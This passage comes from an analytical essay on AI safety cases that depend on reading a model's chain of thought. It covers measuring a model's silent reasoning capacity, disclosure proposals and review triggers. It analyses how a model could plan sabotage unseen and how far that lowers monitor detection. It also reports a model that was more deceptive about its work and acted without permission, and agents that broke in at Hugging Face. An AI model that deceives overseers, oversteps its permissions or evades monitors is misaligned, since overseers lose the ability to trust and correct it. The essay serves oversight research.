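Even a modest rise in depth might explain a large part of the jump. The same analysis draws on Ward and colleagues' work with open models, where having about 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the no-CoT horizon. If that relation held here, a model with twice the depth would have about six times the horizon, and reaching the upper end of Astra's likely range would take about 2.7 times the depth. The researchers have little confidence in the exact figure because the models differed in other ways. Repeating the same layers also probably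 helps less than adding new ones.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects more generally to reassurances of this kind. He had been asking specialists in circuit complexity whether a limit on depth is useful for safety, and they had so far agreed that the limit must be very low to rule out much. Existing proposals set high limits. One counts a model as relying mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations between readable points. A pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so that model could loop 250 times between readable points and still qualify.

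LatentMathBench, a small public benchmark, compares depth more directly with what models can do. It generates random lists of instructions such as "b = b − d", each of which may depend on earlier ones, and the model must give the final value of one variable with no written working. In the first version, Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4 at a 50% success rate.

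The benchmark's creator then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step. Whole-number division, for instance, often gives a small result that a model could guess. New versions used either swaps alone or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, which keep the full range of answers possible. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led every other OpenAI model by a factor of about three.

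A threefold lead is more than the doubling in depth over GPT-4 that Pachocki's statement allows. So either Astra gets more steps out of each layer than earlier models did, or the statement leaves out some of the depth that matters. The benchmark results fit both explanations. Astra's success fell as the lists got longer, which fits a model with a fixed depth, but small errors at each step would produce the same decline in a model without a fixed depth. The benchmark's creator could not get results from Anthropic's newest models, so this test doesn't show whether Astra is unusual among all frontier models or only among OpenAI's.

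OpenAI attributes the jump to Astra being a more capable model. Pachocki has said that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. In its system card, OpenAI reports that control over the chain of thought increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that this control rises along with no-CoT ability. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause the increase in control. That last claim covers only control over the text, so a change in architecture could still have contributed to the longer horizon.

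The person who wrote the questions about the Danube objects that "more intelligent" explains nothing, since a model could use its intelligence in visible text. Some mechanism must let it link more facts without writing out the steps. Looping would be one such mechanism, because each extra pass gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact after working out which fact it needs. Better use of existing layers, which seems to account for most of the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, could also have contributed, but it doesn't explain why so much of the growth came at once. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Sol, added to the system card later in September, followed instructions about its chain of thought only 23.2% of the time, so the increase in control, at least, doesn't extend to the whole generation.

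The cause of the jump affects what a developer should expect from the next model. Greenblatt points out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth after little or no further training. He also asked whether Astra's silent reasoning was a jump above the trend, and the September tests suggest it was. His third question was whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth next time, and published research on this is mixed. The looped model that The Information compared with Astra worked with up to 64 loops in tests, while the largest looped model described in the literature uses two. If extra loops account for much of the jump, the next increase in *C* could come from a change of setting, without a new model generation.

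## What developers state and disclose

A developer doesn't have to tell anyone when it deepens a model by changing a setting. Outsiders therefore rely largely on what the developer publishes to learn about *C*, the model's opaque reasoning capacity. To make the assumption explicit, a safety document would have to state how much the model can do without written reasoning, give evidence for that limit, and commit the developer to some action if the limit no longer holds.

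### The standard in *Loss of Oversight*

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recommended something close to this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. It concludes that current oversight depends on features of today's systems that are likely to erode, including readable reasoning and memory stored as text.

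Taylor's (2026) summary of the report lists "single-forward-pass capabilities" among the properties that developers should track, report and forecast. In an ordinary transformer, those capabilities are nearly the same as *C*, but if a model carries hidden states between tokens, its developer would also have to track the longer chain of computation.

The institute also wants developers to state which properties their safety claims rely on and to forecast whether those properties will last, "so that safety arguments do not silently expire". The safety argument for the coding agent expires in this way when the agent's successor can plan sabotage in its activations. According to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. The experts disagreed about whether designs that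 reason in hidden states will become dominant.

These recommendations would make the assumption explicit. But the institute's summary doesn't propose a level of opaque reasoning capacity at which a developer should stop relying on a monitor, so each developer would have to set its own.

### Positions without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief on chain-of-thought monitoring is the closest thing to a shared industry view. OpenAI addressed the subject in its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra and again in November in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman.

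| Document | Position | Quantity | Evidence | If the position fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, January | Standard architectures can't reason at length without a chain of thought, and this will probably stay true in the near future | None | Theoretical work and Korbak and colleagues' argument from architecture | No specific action, though developers should have other layers of defence |
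| OpenAI on Astra, September | The risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks" | None | Tests found no reasoning hidden in unrelated text | More investigation, and work on other ways to audit models |
| OpenAI on shared standards, November | Nothing specific to opaque reasoning, but criteria for passing a first capability threshold should focus on monitorability | None | Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable | Developers shouldn't pass the threshold until they demonstrate sufficient safeguards |

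The Forum doesn't say what counts as a long sequence of reasoning. Seven months after its brief, Astra's no-CoT horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Whether this contradicts the Forum's position depends on whether 40 minutes of work counts as long, so nobody can show that the position has failed. A developer also couldn't use the position as a value for *C*.

The Forum recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal workings as from its chain of thought. It adds that other considerations may override this advice. It gives an easy example of a worthwhile sacrifice, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability that would make the reasoning much less legible. Developers are more likely to face a large gain with an uncertain effect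 on legibility, and the brief has no rule for that case.

The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' internal chains of thought. It worries that public scrutiny would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look good, which could make it less honest. This concern is reasonable, but without published chains of thought, outsiders can't check legibility themselves and have to rely on evidence from the developer or from evaluators with private access.

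OpenAI's phrase about "lower reasoning tasks" comes closer to the assumption a control argument needs, but the overview doesn't define how much reasoning counts as "lower" or list the harms that require no more than that. It also doesn't use the AI Security Institute's horizon estimate, which appears in OpenAI's longer system card, to set that limit. OpenAI's evidence concerns a different premise, that Astra doesn't hide reasoning in ordinary text. If that is true, a monitor has a better chance of understanding what Astra writes, but it doesn't limit what Astra can work out without writing anything.

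OpenAI could answer that it isn't making a control argument. In the overview, it calls alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. A developer that bases its case on the model's good behaviour doesn't need a bound on *C* in the same way, but it does have to support the argument that the model is trustworthy.

That answer works less well for models still in training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Sandboxing restricts what a model can reach, so it works whether or not the model's reasoning is readable. For any harm the sandbox might not prevent, OpenAI would need to know how much the model can plan without writing its reasoning down.

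During training and before deployment, the company evaluates monitorability, which it defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These evaluations don't give a value for *C*, because a model can score well if it usually writes out its reasoning, even if it could reason without doing so.

### Frameworks and their triggers

A number matters more if it triggers an obligation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such triggers for certain capabilities. The April 2025 version, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as "tracked" categories. When a model reaches the High level in one of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

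Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are only "research" categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests and descriptions of the threat. Opaque reasoning is neither a research category nor a tracked one. Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If its silent reasoning had improved just as much but its cyber skills had stayed the same, that improvement alone would not have crossed a tracked threshold in the 2025 version.

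Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have procedures that could include a bound. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy containing this requirement. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. If an affirmative case or a response plan relies on a chain-of-thought monitor, its reviewers could ask for the value of *C* that makes the monitor sufficient.

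### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), it describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, making it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

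Some of OpenAI's guidelines are directly relevant to the assumptions in a control argument. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognize tests, and to set thresholds that block a run. A developer could treat *C* the same way and stop a run when a no-CoT score exceeds the level in the safety case.

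The procedure for reviewing a safety case seems well suited to finding an unstated assumption. Bu Shuqing describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The developer also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

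A sharp rise in silent reasoning could be a discovery of this kind, but unless the safety case had stated how much silent reasoning it allowed, staff would mistake the new score for ordinary progress. The timing is also useful, because OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which a check before the run would have missed.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI wrote in November that it requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. A developer following both rules should use that review to revise *R*, the least serial reasoning that any harmful plan requires, because employees may give the model files and tools that it never had in a training sandbox.

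### Perplexity as a threshold

In their November post, Altman and Brockman propose that the industry base its capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

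Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

In an earlier essay, dated 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Altman, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* (2026), expects monitorability and alignment to be the limits on progress in the immediate term. The proposal would have developers demonstrate improvements before each threshold, but the November post doesn't specify a monitorability test or a passing score.

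InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is partly an advantage for a control argument, because a model normally predicts each token in a single forward pass with no written working, so perplexity reflects what the model can do without a chain of thought. But most tokens in ordinary text depend more on grammar and knowledge than on long reasoning. A model's capacity for silent planning could probably rise a lot with little change in its perplexity, so perplexity can't replace a no-CoT test.

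### What Redwood asks companies to report

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies regularly provide externally verified information on how much their architectures allow models to reason or communicate in hidden states. Companies would also share evidence about monitorability with outside experts and publish a policy on architectures that could make monitoring harder.

Redwood would apply this to every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. It wants public understanding to keep up with research on new architectures. It also points out that a company can drop an unmonitorable design more cheaply early in development. By the time the model is ready for release, the company has paid for the training and wants to recover the cost.

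OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so a rule limited to released models would not have required a report on the model's depth and monitorability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to comply with Californian and European law, applies to models it has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. That is narrower than Redwood's rule, though the exception covers the risk that matters most to a control argument.

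Outside experts would see the company's unredacted results on monitorability, check that it had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish what they found. Redwood suggests stress tests of whether a model can do hidden work without its monitor noticing. It also suggests examining real misbehaviour from deployment for the largest steps of reasoning that the model didn't write down. The deployment evidence seems the most useful of what Redwood requests for estimating *C*, because it comes from real work instead of puzzles. It could raise the estimate but not lower it, since the model may not have needed its full capacity.

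In the policy document, a company would explain which architectures it considers risky, what test results would persuade it that a suspect design can be monitored safely, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Publishing the policy before it builds a better model would make it harder for the company to decide afterward that the loss of monitorability was acceptable.

### Depth without the design

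Redwood's suggested unit, a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, would reveal a model's approximate depth to competitors but little else about its design. If a company reported three times the depth of Gemma 3 1B, which is 5,928 steps at about 76 steps per layer, its model could have 78 layers that run once, 39 that run twice, or 26 that run three times. A wider network would need slightly fewer layers to reach the same number of steps.

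If the model instead fed hidden states back at every token, the multiple would be far larger, provided the company counted the whole output and not a single token. The report would then show that the model has a long hidden chain, which is what Redwood most wants companies to disclose.

Pachocki's remark that OpenAI's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 has nearly the right form. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't convert the multiple into a number of steps. They could if the reference model were open-weight. The remark also came without a method or outside verification. Redwood also asks companies to give the greatest depth among near-frontier models in real use and the depth of the models their staff use most, so a company couldn't meet the request by describing only its shallowest model.

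### Silent ability compared with overall ability

Redwood offers a model's ability without written reasoning (no-CoT ability) as an additional or alternative measure. It suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. A developer would calculate one ECI score with written reasoning and another without it, after fine-tuning the model enough to bring out its no-CoT ability. The developer would then compare how much any change in architecture or training raised each score with the historical pattern.

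Suppose, with invented numbers, that no-CoT ECI has usually risen by 5 points for every 10 points of overall ECI. A new training method then raises the overall index by 4 points and the no-CoT index by 6. At the usual rate, the no-CoT index would have risen by 2, so the extra 4 points suggest that the method favours silent reasoning. This comparison could reveal a problem that measuring depth would miss, such as training that teaches a model to do more within its existing layers.

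The comparison is less useful as a bound. If the next model gains 20 points overall and 10 without written reasoning, it fits the historical pattern exactly, so the comparison doesn't flag it. But its ability without written reasoning has grown by more than in the first case, and so has the threat to the control argument, because *R* doesn't rise with the overall index. A safety case therefore needs the absolute no-CoT result as well as the comparison. Redwood would ideally give most weight to abilities such as subverting safeguards, which would also make the result more relevant to harmful planning than a general index.

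Redwood suggests sharing evidence about every six months, and potentially whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Only 133 days separated GPT-5.5 from Astra, so a six-month schedule could have missed the jump between them. If that jump came mostly from better use of existing layers, a depth-based trigger might have missed it too, and one based on no-CoT scores would have been more reliable. Models have kept changing since, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

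### Trade secrets and outside verification

Redwood concedes that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this. Disclosing a depth multiple would reveal little. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly what fraction of their research computing, and how many researchers, they devote to architectures that could reduce monitorability. This request would probably harm companies' competitive position most, because it would show competitors where a company expects progress before it has a product to sell.

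The proposal doesn't include a response from any developer. OpenAI has since published its models' perplexity over time, despite calling the information competitively sensitive. But InfoCom notes that the values come from the company's internal code and that third parties can't verify them. They couldn't verify a published depth figure either if it came from a developer's internal code.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), evaluators may get access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, and may talk with the engineers responsible, depending on what an assessment requires. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected public and unreleased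 models.

Apollo will assess four claims, one of which is "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". This claim combines most of the premises of a control argument, including the comparison of *C* with *R*. A result that specified how much silent reasoning a model could do before the claim became false would be more useful to a safety case than a yes or no, since the next model could be compared with that limit.

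Apollo plans to publish two reports, including one on detectability. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

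The last condition matters for depth because Redwood suggested interviewing employees to verify depth without seeing the architecture. Under these terms, if an engineer told Apollo that a model's loops share a cache, Apollo would still need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing this. Access to the source code could provide that evidence, if OpenAI granted it for this purpose.

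Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement it and five other companies signed in September.

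## How the case should weaken as capacity grows

A developer that states how much opaque reasoning its safety case allows can also decide in advance what to do when a new model exceeds that amount. It is better for the case to weaken in stated steps, each with its own list of safeguards for the developer to add, than to be dropped entirely. Dropping it would let one high test score end a deployment, which gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly or to dispute the result. It would also discard useful evidence, since a monitor that reads the chain of thought doesn't become worthless as soon as *C*, the model's opaque reasoning capacity, passes a limit.

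### What has to stay true

The case should list the conditions under which it holds: the model, its architecture class, its measured capacity, the margin and an expiry date. The clause for a coding agent had most of these. In its invented numbers, the capacity *C* was ten minutes, and *R*, the least serial reasoning that any harmful plan requires, was 60 minutes. The clause required *R* to be at least four times *C*, so *C* would reach the margin at 15 minutes.

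"The model" should mean one set of weights together with its settings. If engineers fine-tune it or let it run more loops per token, it counts as a different model for this purpose, even if the product keeps its name.

The architecture class is broader, for example "transformers in which every unwritten chain of reasoning ends within a single forward pass". If the developer names the class separately, the developer can reuse the same form of depth argument for every model in the class, and engineers can see at the design stage when a proposal falls outside it.

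The safety case needs to include the success rate for the measured capacity, the test date and a description of the training that preceded the test. Without the success rate, someone could later compare a horizon measured at 50% success with a limit meant for 1% success, and the model would look much safer than it is.

Conditions can also fail without any change to the model. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a safety case may fall short in operation because it relied on wrong assumptions about how people would interact with the technology. With a coding agent, the likely mistake is to assume that engineers won't give it more permissions, each of which can lower *R*.

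### Indicators that belong to a claim

Aviation engineers have a method for noticing when conditions like these stop holding. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, illustrate it with an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors. The harm is running off the side of the runway, and the example target is at most one such event per million taxi operations. Several barriers help prevent it, including runtime monitoring, backup systems and emergency braking.

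Suppose the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway faster in good weather, and lets them stray further from the centreline before a backup takes over. No accident follows, so the operator keeps the change and perhaps makes another. The aircraft now operate outside what the safety case claimed, although there have still been no accidents. Safety engineers call this *practical drift*, and Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with traffic that is exceeding the speed limit.

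Denney and Pai's remedy is to attach indicators to the claims in a safety case. An indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events the measurement covers. An example is "at most one runway departure in a million taxi operations". The idea of linking measurements to changes in the argument comes from earlier work on dynamic safety cases, including *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Denney and Pai think earlier methods helped engineers find which part of an argument had failed but gave them little help in working out how much the risk had risen. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024.

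Engineers can count failed handovers to a backup system during normal taxiing, but a plan that a model works out in its activations leaves nothing to count. Indicators for *C* therefore have to come from deliberate tests, with exposure measured in test questions or model releases instead of months of service.

### What should trigger a review

The table gives four indicators for the coding agent. The thresholds are invented.

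| What staff measure | What triggers a review | When they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tasks solved without written reasoning, after training to raise the score | One or more out of 300 | For every new or fine-tuned model |
| Opaque serial depth over a whole output | More than 1.5 times the depth in the safety case | Before training, and at every change of settings |
| No-CoT horizon | More than double or less than half the forecast | For every new model |
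| Benchmarks on which the model scores 98% or more | More than one in five | At every run of the test suite |

The 300 tasks show whether *C* has crossed the margin, since failing all of them supports the claim that the model's success rate is below 1%. If the model succeeds once, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, though it may still be below 1%. A longer test could restore the original claim if the model succeeds only once in about 475 tasks. But the developer has to fix the test's length in advance, or staff could keep adding tasks until the result looked acceptable.

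A change of architecture should trigger a review before training. Any new channel that carries activations between outputs, sessions or agents should also trigger one, whatever the depth ratio.

If a model scores far above the forecast, the developer can't trust the expiry date it calculated from the same trend, while a score far below the forecast casts doubt on the test.

When a model saturates a test, the developer no longer has an upper estimate of *C*. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks, which would have triggered a review under the invented rule. GPT-5.5 reached that score on four, too few to trigger one. Until harder tests exist, the developer should treat the unknown capacity as high.

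Developers already use some similar triggers for other purposes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its model reports if a model's capabilities change through post-training or if new integrations raise the risk. New integrations are a good trigger for reassessing *R*.

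Schulz has also set up prediction markets on whether leading models will stop reasoning in text or start to encode their reasoning. These could give some warning to companies that build on other developers' models, but a developer should know more about its own plans than it could learn from a market.

The developer also has to decide what happens while a review is under way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. A review of *C* would take days or weeks, but the same default makes sense. The case should lose strength when the trigger occurs and regain it only if the review finds that nothing important has changed.

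### Why an expiry date can't replace a test

A developer can estimate an expiry date from the trend in no-CoT horizons. If capacity doubles every *D* days, the time before it reaches a limit is

days = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(limit/*C*)

For example, if a model's capacity is three minutes and the limit is six, capacity must double once to reach the limit. That would take 373 days on Ward and colleagues' central trend and 167 days at the fast end of their interval.

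The coding agent has less room, because its *C* is ten minutes and its limit is 15. The formula gives 218 days on the central trend and 98 at the fast end. The clause was to lapse after six months, which is early enough on the central trend but about 12 weeks too late at the fast end. (This assumes that capacity at a 1% success rate grows as quickly as the 50% horizon, which nobody has checked.)

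The date is when the developer should expect a successor to exceed the limit, not when the deployed model will become dangerous, since a deployed model doesn't gain layers. It is useful for planning because replacement safeguards take time to build. In August 2026, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads were still on hold because the company hadn't finished moving them to more secure systems, Help Net Security reported. An old test result also becomes less reliable as people find better prompts and build new tools around the model.

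The jump to Astra shows why the developer shouldn't rely on the date alone. OpenAI released Astra 133 days after GPT-5.5, before either the 167-day or the 373-day deadline would have passed. But even the lowest estimate of Astra's horizon, eight minutes, is above the six-minute limit, so a developer that checked only the date would have put Astra under a safety case that no longer applied.

So an expiry date should be used only to bring a review forward, and developers should test every new model even if the date hasn't passed. Ward and colleagues' suite takes little computing power, so the computation required is a weak objection to testing every model. Even the small, informal set of questions in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* revealed a large difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A quick test like that couldn't support a ceiling on *C*, but a developer could use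 it to learn within a day that the old ceiling needs to be reassessed.

### Three bands for a clean chain of thought

The weight to give a clean chain of thought depends on where *C* lies relative to the margin. The table applies this to the coding agent, using the earlier formula for how many intermediate results of a 60-minute plan must appear in the text.

| Position of *C* | Range | Readable results the plan must leave | Value of a clean chain of thought |
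|---|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | Under 15 minutes | Four or more | Strong evidence |
| Inside the margin | 15 to 60 minutes | One to three | Supporting evidence only |
| Above the margin | 60 minutes or more | Possibly none | None |

When the model's opaque reasoning capacity is below the margin, the developer can base its claim about the listed plans on the monitor, provided that tests show the monitor can read what the model writes and catch those plans in it. Plans that need less reasoning still require a separate argument.

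While opaque reasoning capacity is within the margin, a reviewer could cross out every sentence of the case that relies on the chain of thought, and the rest should still justify the deployment. It may do so with less confidence than the developer wants, and the monitor can make up some of the difference. Once capacity is above the margin, the rest must justify the deployment with all the confidence claimed in the case.

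The developer should keep the monitor running in every capacity band. A clean chain of thought becomes weaker evidence of safety as capacity grows, but a written plan to sabotage the employer's code is as alarming from a model that can reason silently for an hour as from one that can do so for a minute.

The same model can be in different bands in different deployments. If a second product only answers questions about documents and every harmful plan there would take eight hours of reasoning, *C* can reach two hours before it enters the margin. The developer might therefore keep full credit for the monitor in that product after losing it for the coding agent.

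These steps work best when capacity grows gradually but, judging by Astra, it may not. Astra's horizon was probably between five and 13 times that of GPT-5.5. The same jump would take the coding agent's *C* from ten minutes to between 50 and 130 minutes, which ranges from near the top of the margin to well above it. The developer would have little or no time in the middle band to prepare, so it has to build the safeguards for the highest band while the model is still in the lowest one.

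Astra is hard to assign to a band. Its 50% horizon is likely 15 to 40 minutes, which is within the coding agent's margin. But the clause defines *C* at a much lower success rate, where the horizon would be longer and the existing tests provide almost no evidence. If the developer counts unknown capacity as high, Astra belongs in the top band.

### How much detection the monitors lose

A simple formula shows what happens to detection as more plans fit inside a model's opaque capacity. Let *f* be the share of harmful plans that the model can work out silently. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors catch 95% of plans when the model writes them down, but only 55% when they have to judge from its actions alone. Then

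detection = 0.95(1 − *f*) + 0.55*f*

| Share of plans that fit (*f*) | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |

The fall from 95% to 91% means that the monitors miss nearly twice as many plans. The absence of an alert also becomes weaker evidence that there is no harmful plan. If we ignore false alarms, it divides the odds of a harmful plan by 20 when *f* is zero, by 11 when *f* is 0.1 and by only four when *f* is 0.5.

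The 55% is close to how often GPT-5.5 and Astra spotted sabotage from an agent's actions alone. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, both models caught 99% of the sabotage when they could also read the agent's reasoning. Neither could write out its own reasoning, so a monitor that could think at length might do better.

The formula is too optimistic for a control argument in two respects. First, it treats *f* as though the model picked its plan at random, whereas a model trying to defeat the safeguards would choose a plan it can work out silently. If *f* is 0.1 and the model has five independent plans to choose from, the chance that at least one fits within its capacity is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, and detection falls to 79%. As the number of plans grows, detection approaches 55%.

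The 55% may not stay constant either. Redwood Research points out that a model with more room for hidden reasoning could use it to plan actions that are harder to notice. If detection from actions fell to 40% while *f* rose to 0.5, the total would be about 68% instead of 75%.

Some harms require several suspicious acts. If monitors have an independent 55% chance of noticing each act, they will notice at least one of three 91% of the time. Monitoring actions is therefore a better replacement for reading the chain of thought when a harm requires several acts than when one is enough.

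### What the case can rest on instead

As the chain of thought provides weaker evidence, the developer can base the claim on other safeguards instead. All of them have drawbacks, and none suits every harm.

Monitoring actions is the closest substitute. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool-using work by Astra after deciding in August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reports that the system examines actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, and that classifiers also inspect the model's activations at every token. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. That may be fast enough to catch slow sabotage of a codebase, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in a second.

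Restricting the agent's access helps with fast harms. Removing permissions can also raise *R*, which sometimes moves the deployment back into a lower band, but the agent can then do less of its job.

Containment goes further by cutting a model off from systems it could harm. It is most practical in training, and OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train with no live internet access. But the company also concluded from its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI expects alignment and controls on the wider system to matter more once people use a model for practical work, because a useful agent needs access to real files and networks.

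A developer could also argue from evidence about the model's aims. This replaces part of the control argument with a trustworthiness argument, which is harder to support, and the developer should make that replacement explicit. Otherwise, a developer who can no longer assume that the model *can't* plan sabotage unseen could quietly rely on an impression that the model wouldn't want to.

If these safeguards together aren't enough, the deployment has to narrow. The coding agent might keep suggesting changes but lose the ability to merge them, or work only on projects where an error would do little damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and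 then restored limited access.

A developer can also regain credit for the chain of thought. Schulz thinks that if tests show a model can encode its reasoning, the developer must either abandon a safety case based on monitoring or retrain the model with less of the pressure that encourages encoding. Similarly, if a model exceeds the limit because of extra loops, the developer could reduce the number of loops. The developer should then repeat the full set of tests, since training with the extra loops may have taught the model shortcuts that it can still use with fewer.

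### What carries over to the next model

A developer that releases a model every few months can't rebuild every safety case from scratch. But some evidence about one generation is a much better guide to the next than other evidence is.

The depth calculation carries over most easily, because the bound stays the same if the architecture, settings and longest text are unchanged. It has to be recalculated for a new design.

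Developers can reuse the method behind the no-CoT tests on a new model, but they need to measure the scores again. The questions can leak into training data or become too easy, so developers also need to write new long tasks before a model saturates the old ones.

Much of the evidence for *R* is about people and safeguards rather than the model. If a red team took an hour to work out a plan against a particular set of permissions, that timing is still accurate after the developer changes the model. But the new model may already know part of the plan, so the developer can reuse the old timings only as a starting point.

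Evidence about the monitor depends on how the model writes, and that changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A detection rate measured on one model's text therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next model's text.

The same is true of evidence about aims. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled its release less than a month after Astra came out, though it hopes to train further models from the same base. If alignment can get worse within one product line in a few weeks, a developer can't assume that good behaviour carries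 over from one version to the next.

A containment test is only as good as the model used in it. A sandbox that held against last year's model may not hold against this year's, so OpenAI has its strongest models keep trying to break out of its own sandbox.

Evidence that an older model was dangerous should count for more in assessing its successor than evidence that it was safe. If the older model could work out a plan silently, the developer should assume that its successor can too until tests suggest otherwise. Abilities sometimes decline between releases, but overestimating *C* is safer than underestimating it.

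Feakins and colleagues would want more than a comparison of test results. They criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, when developers argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, safety cases also rest on design decisions made throughout development. For opaque reasoning, a record of why engineers chose a shallow architecture or rejected a hidden memory is evidence the next model's team can build on.

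### Pressure to move the limits

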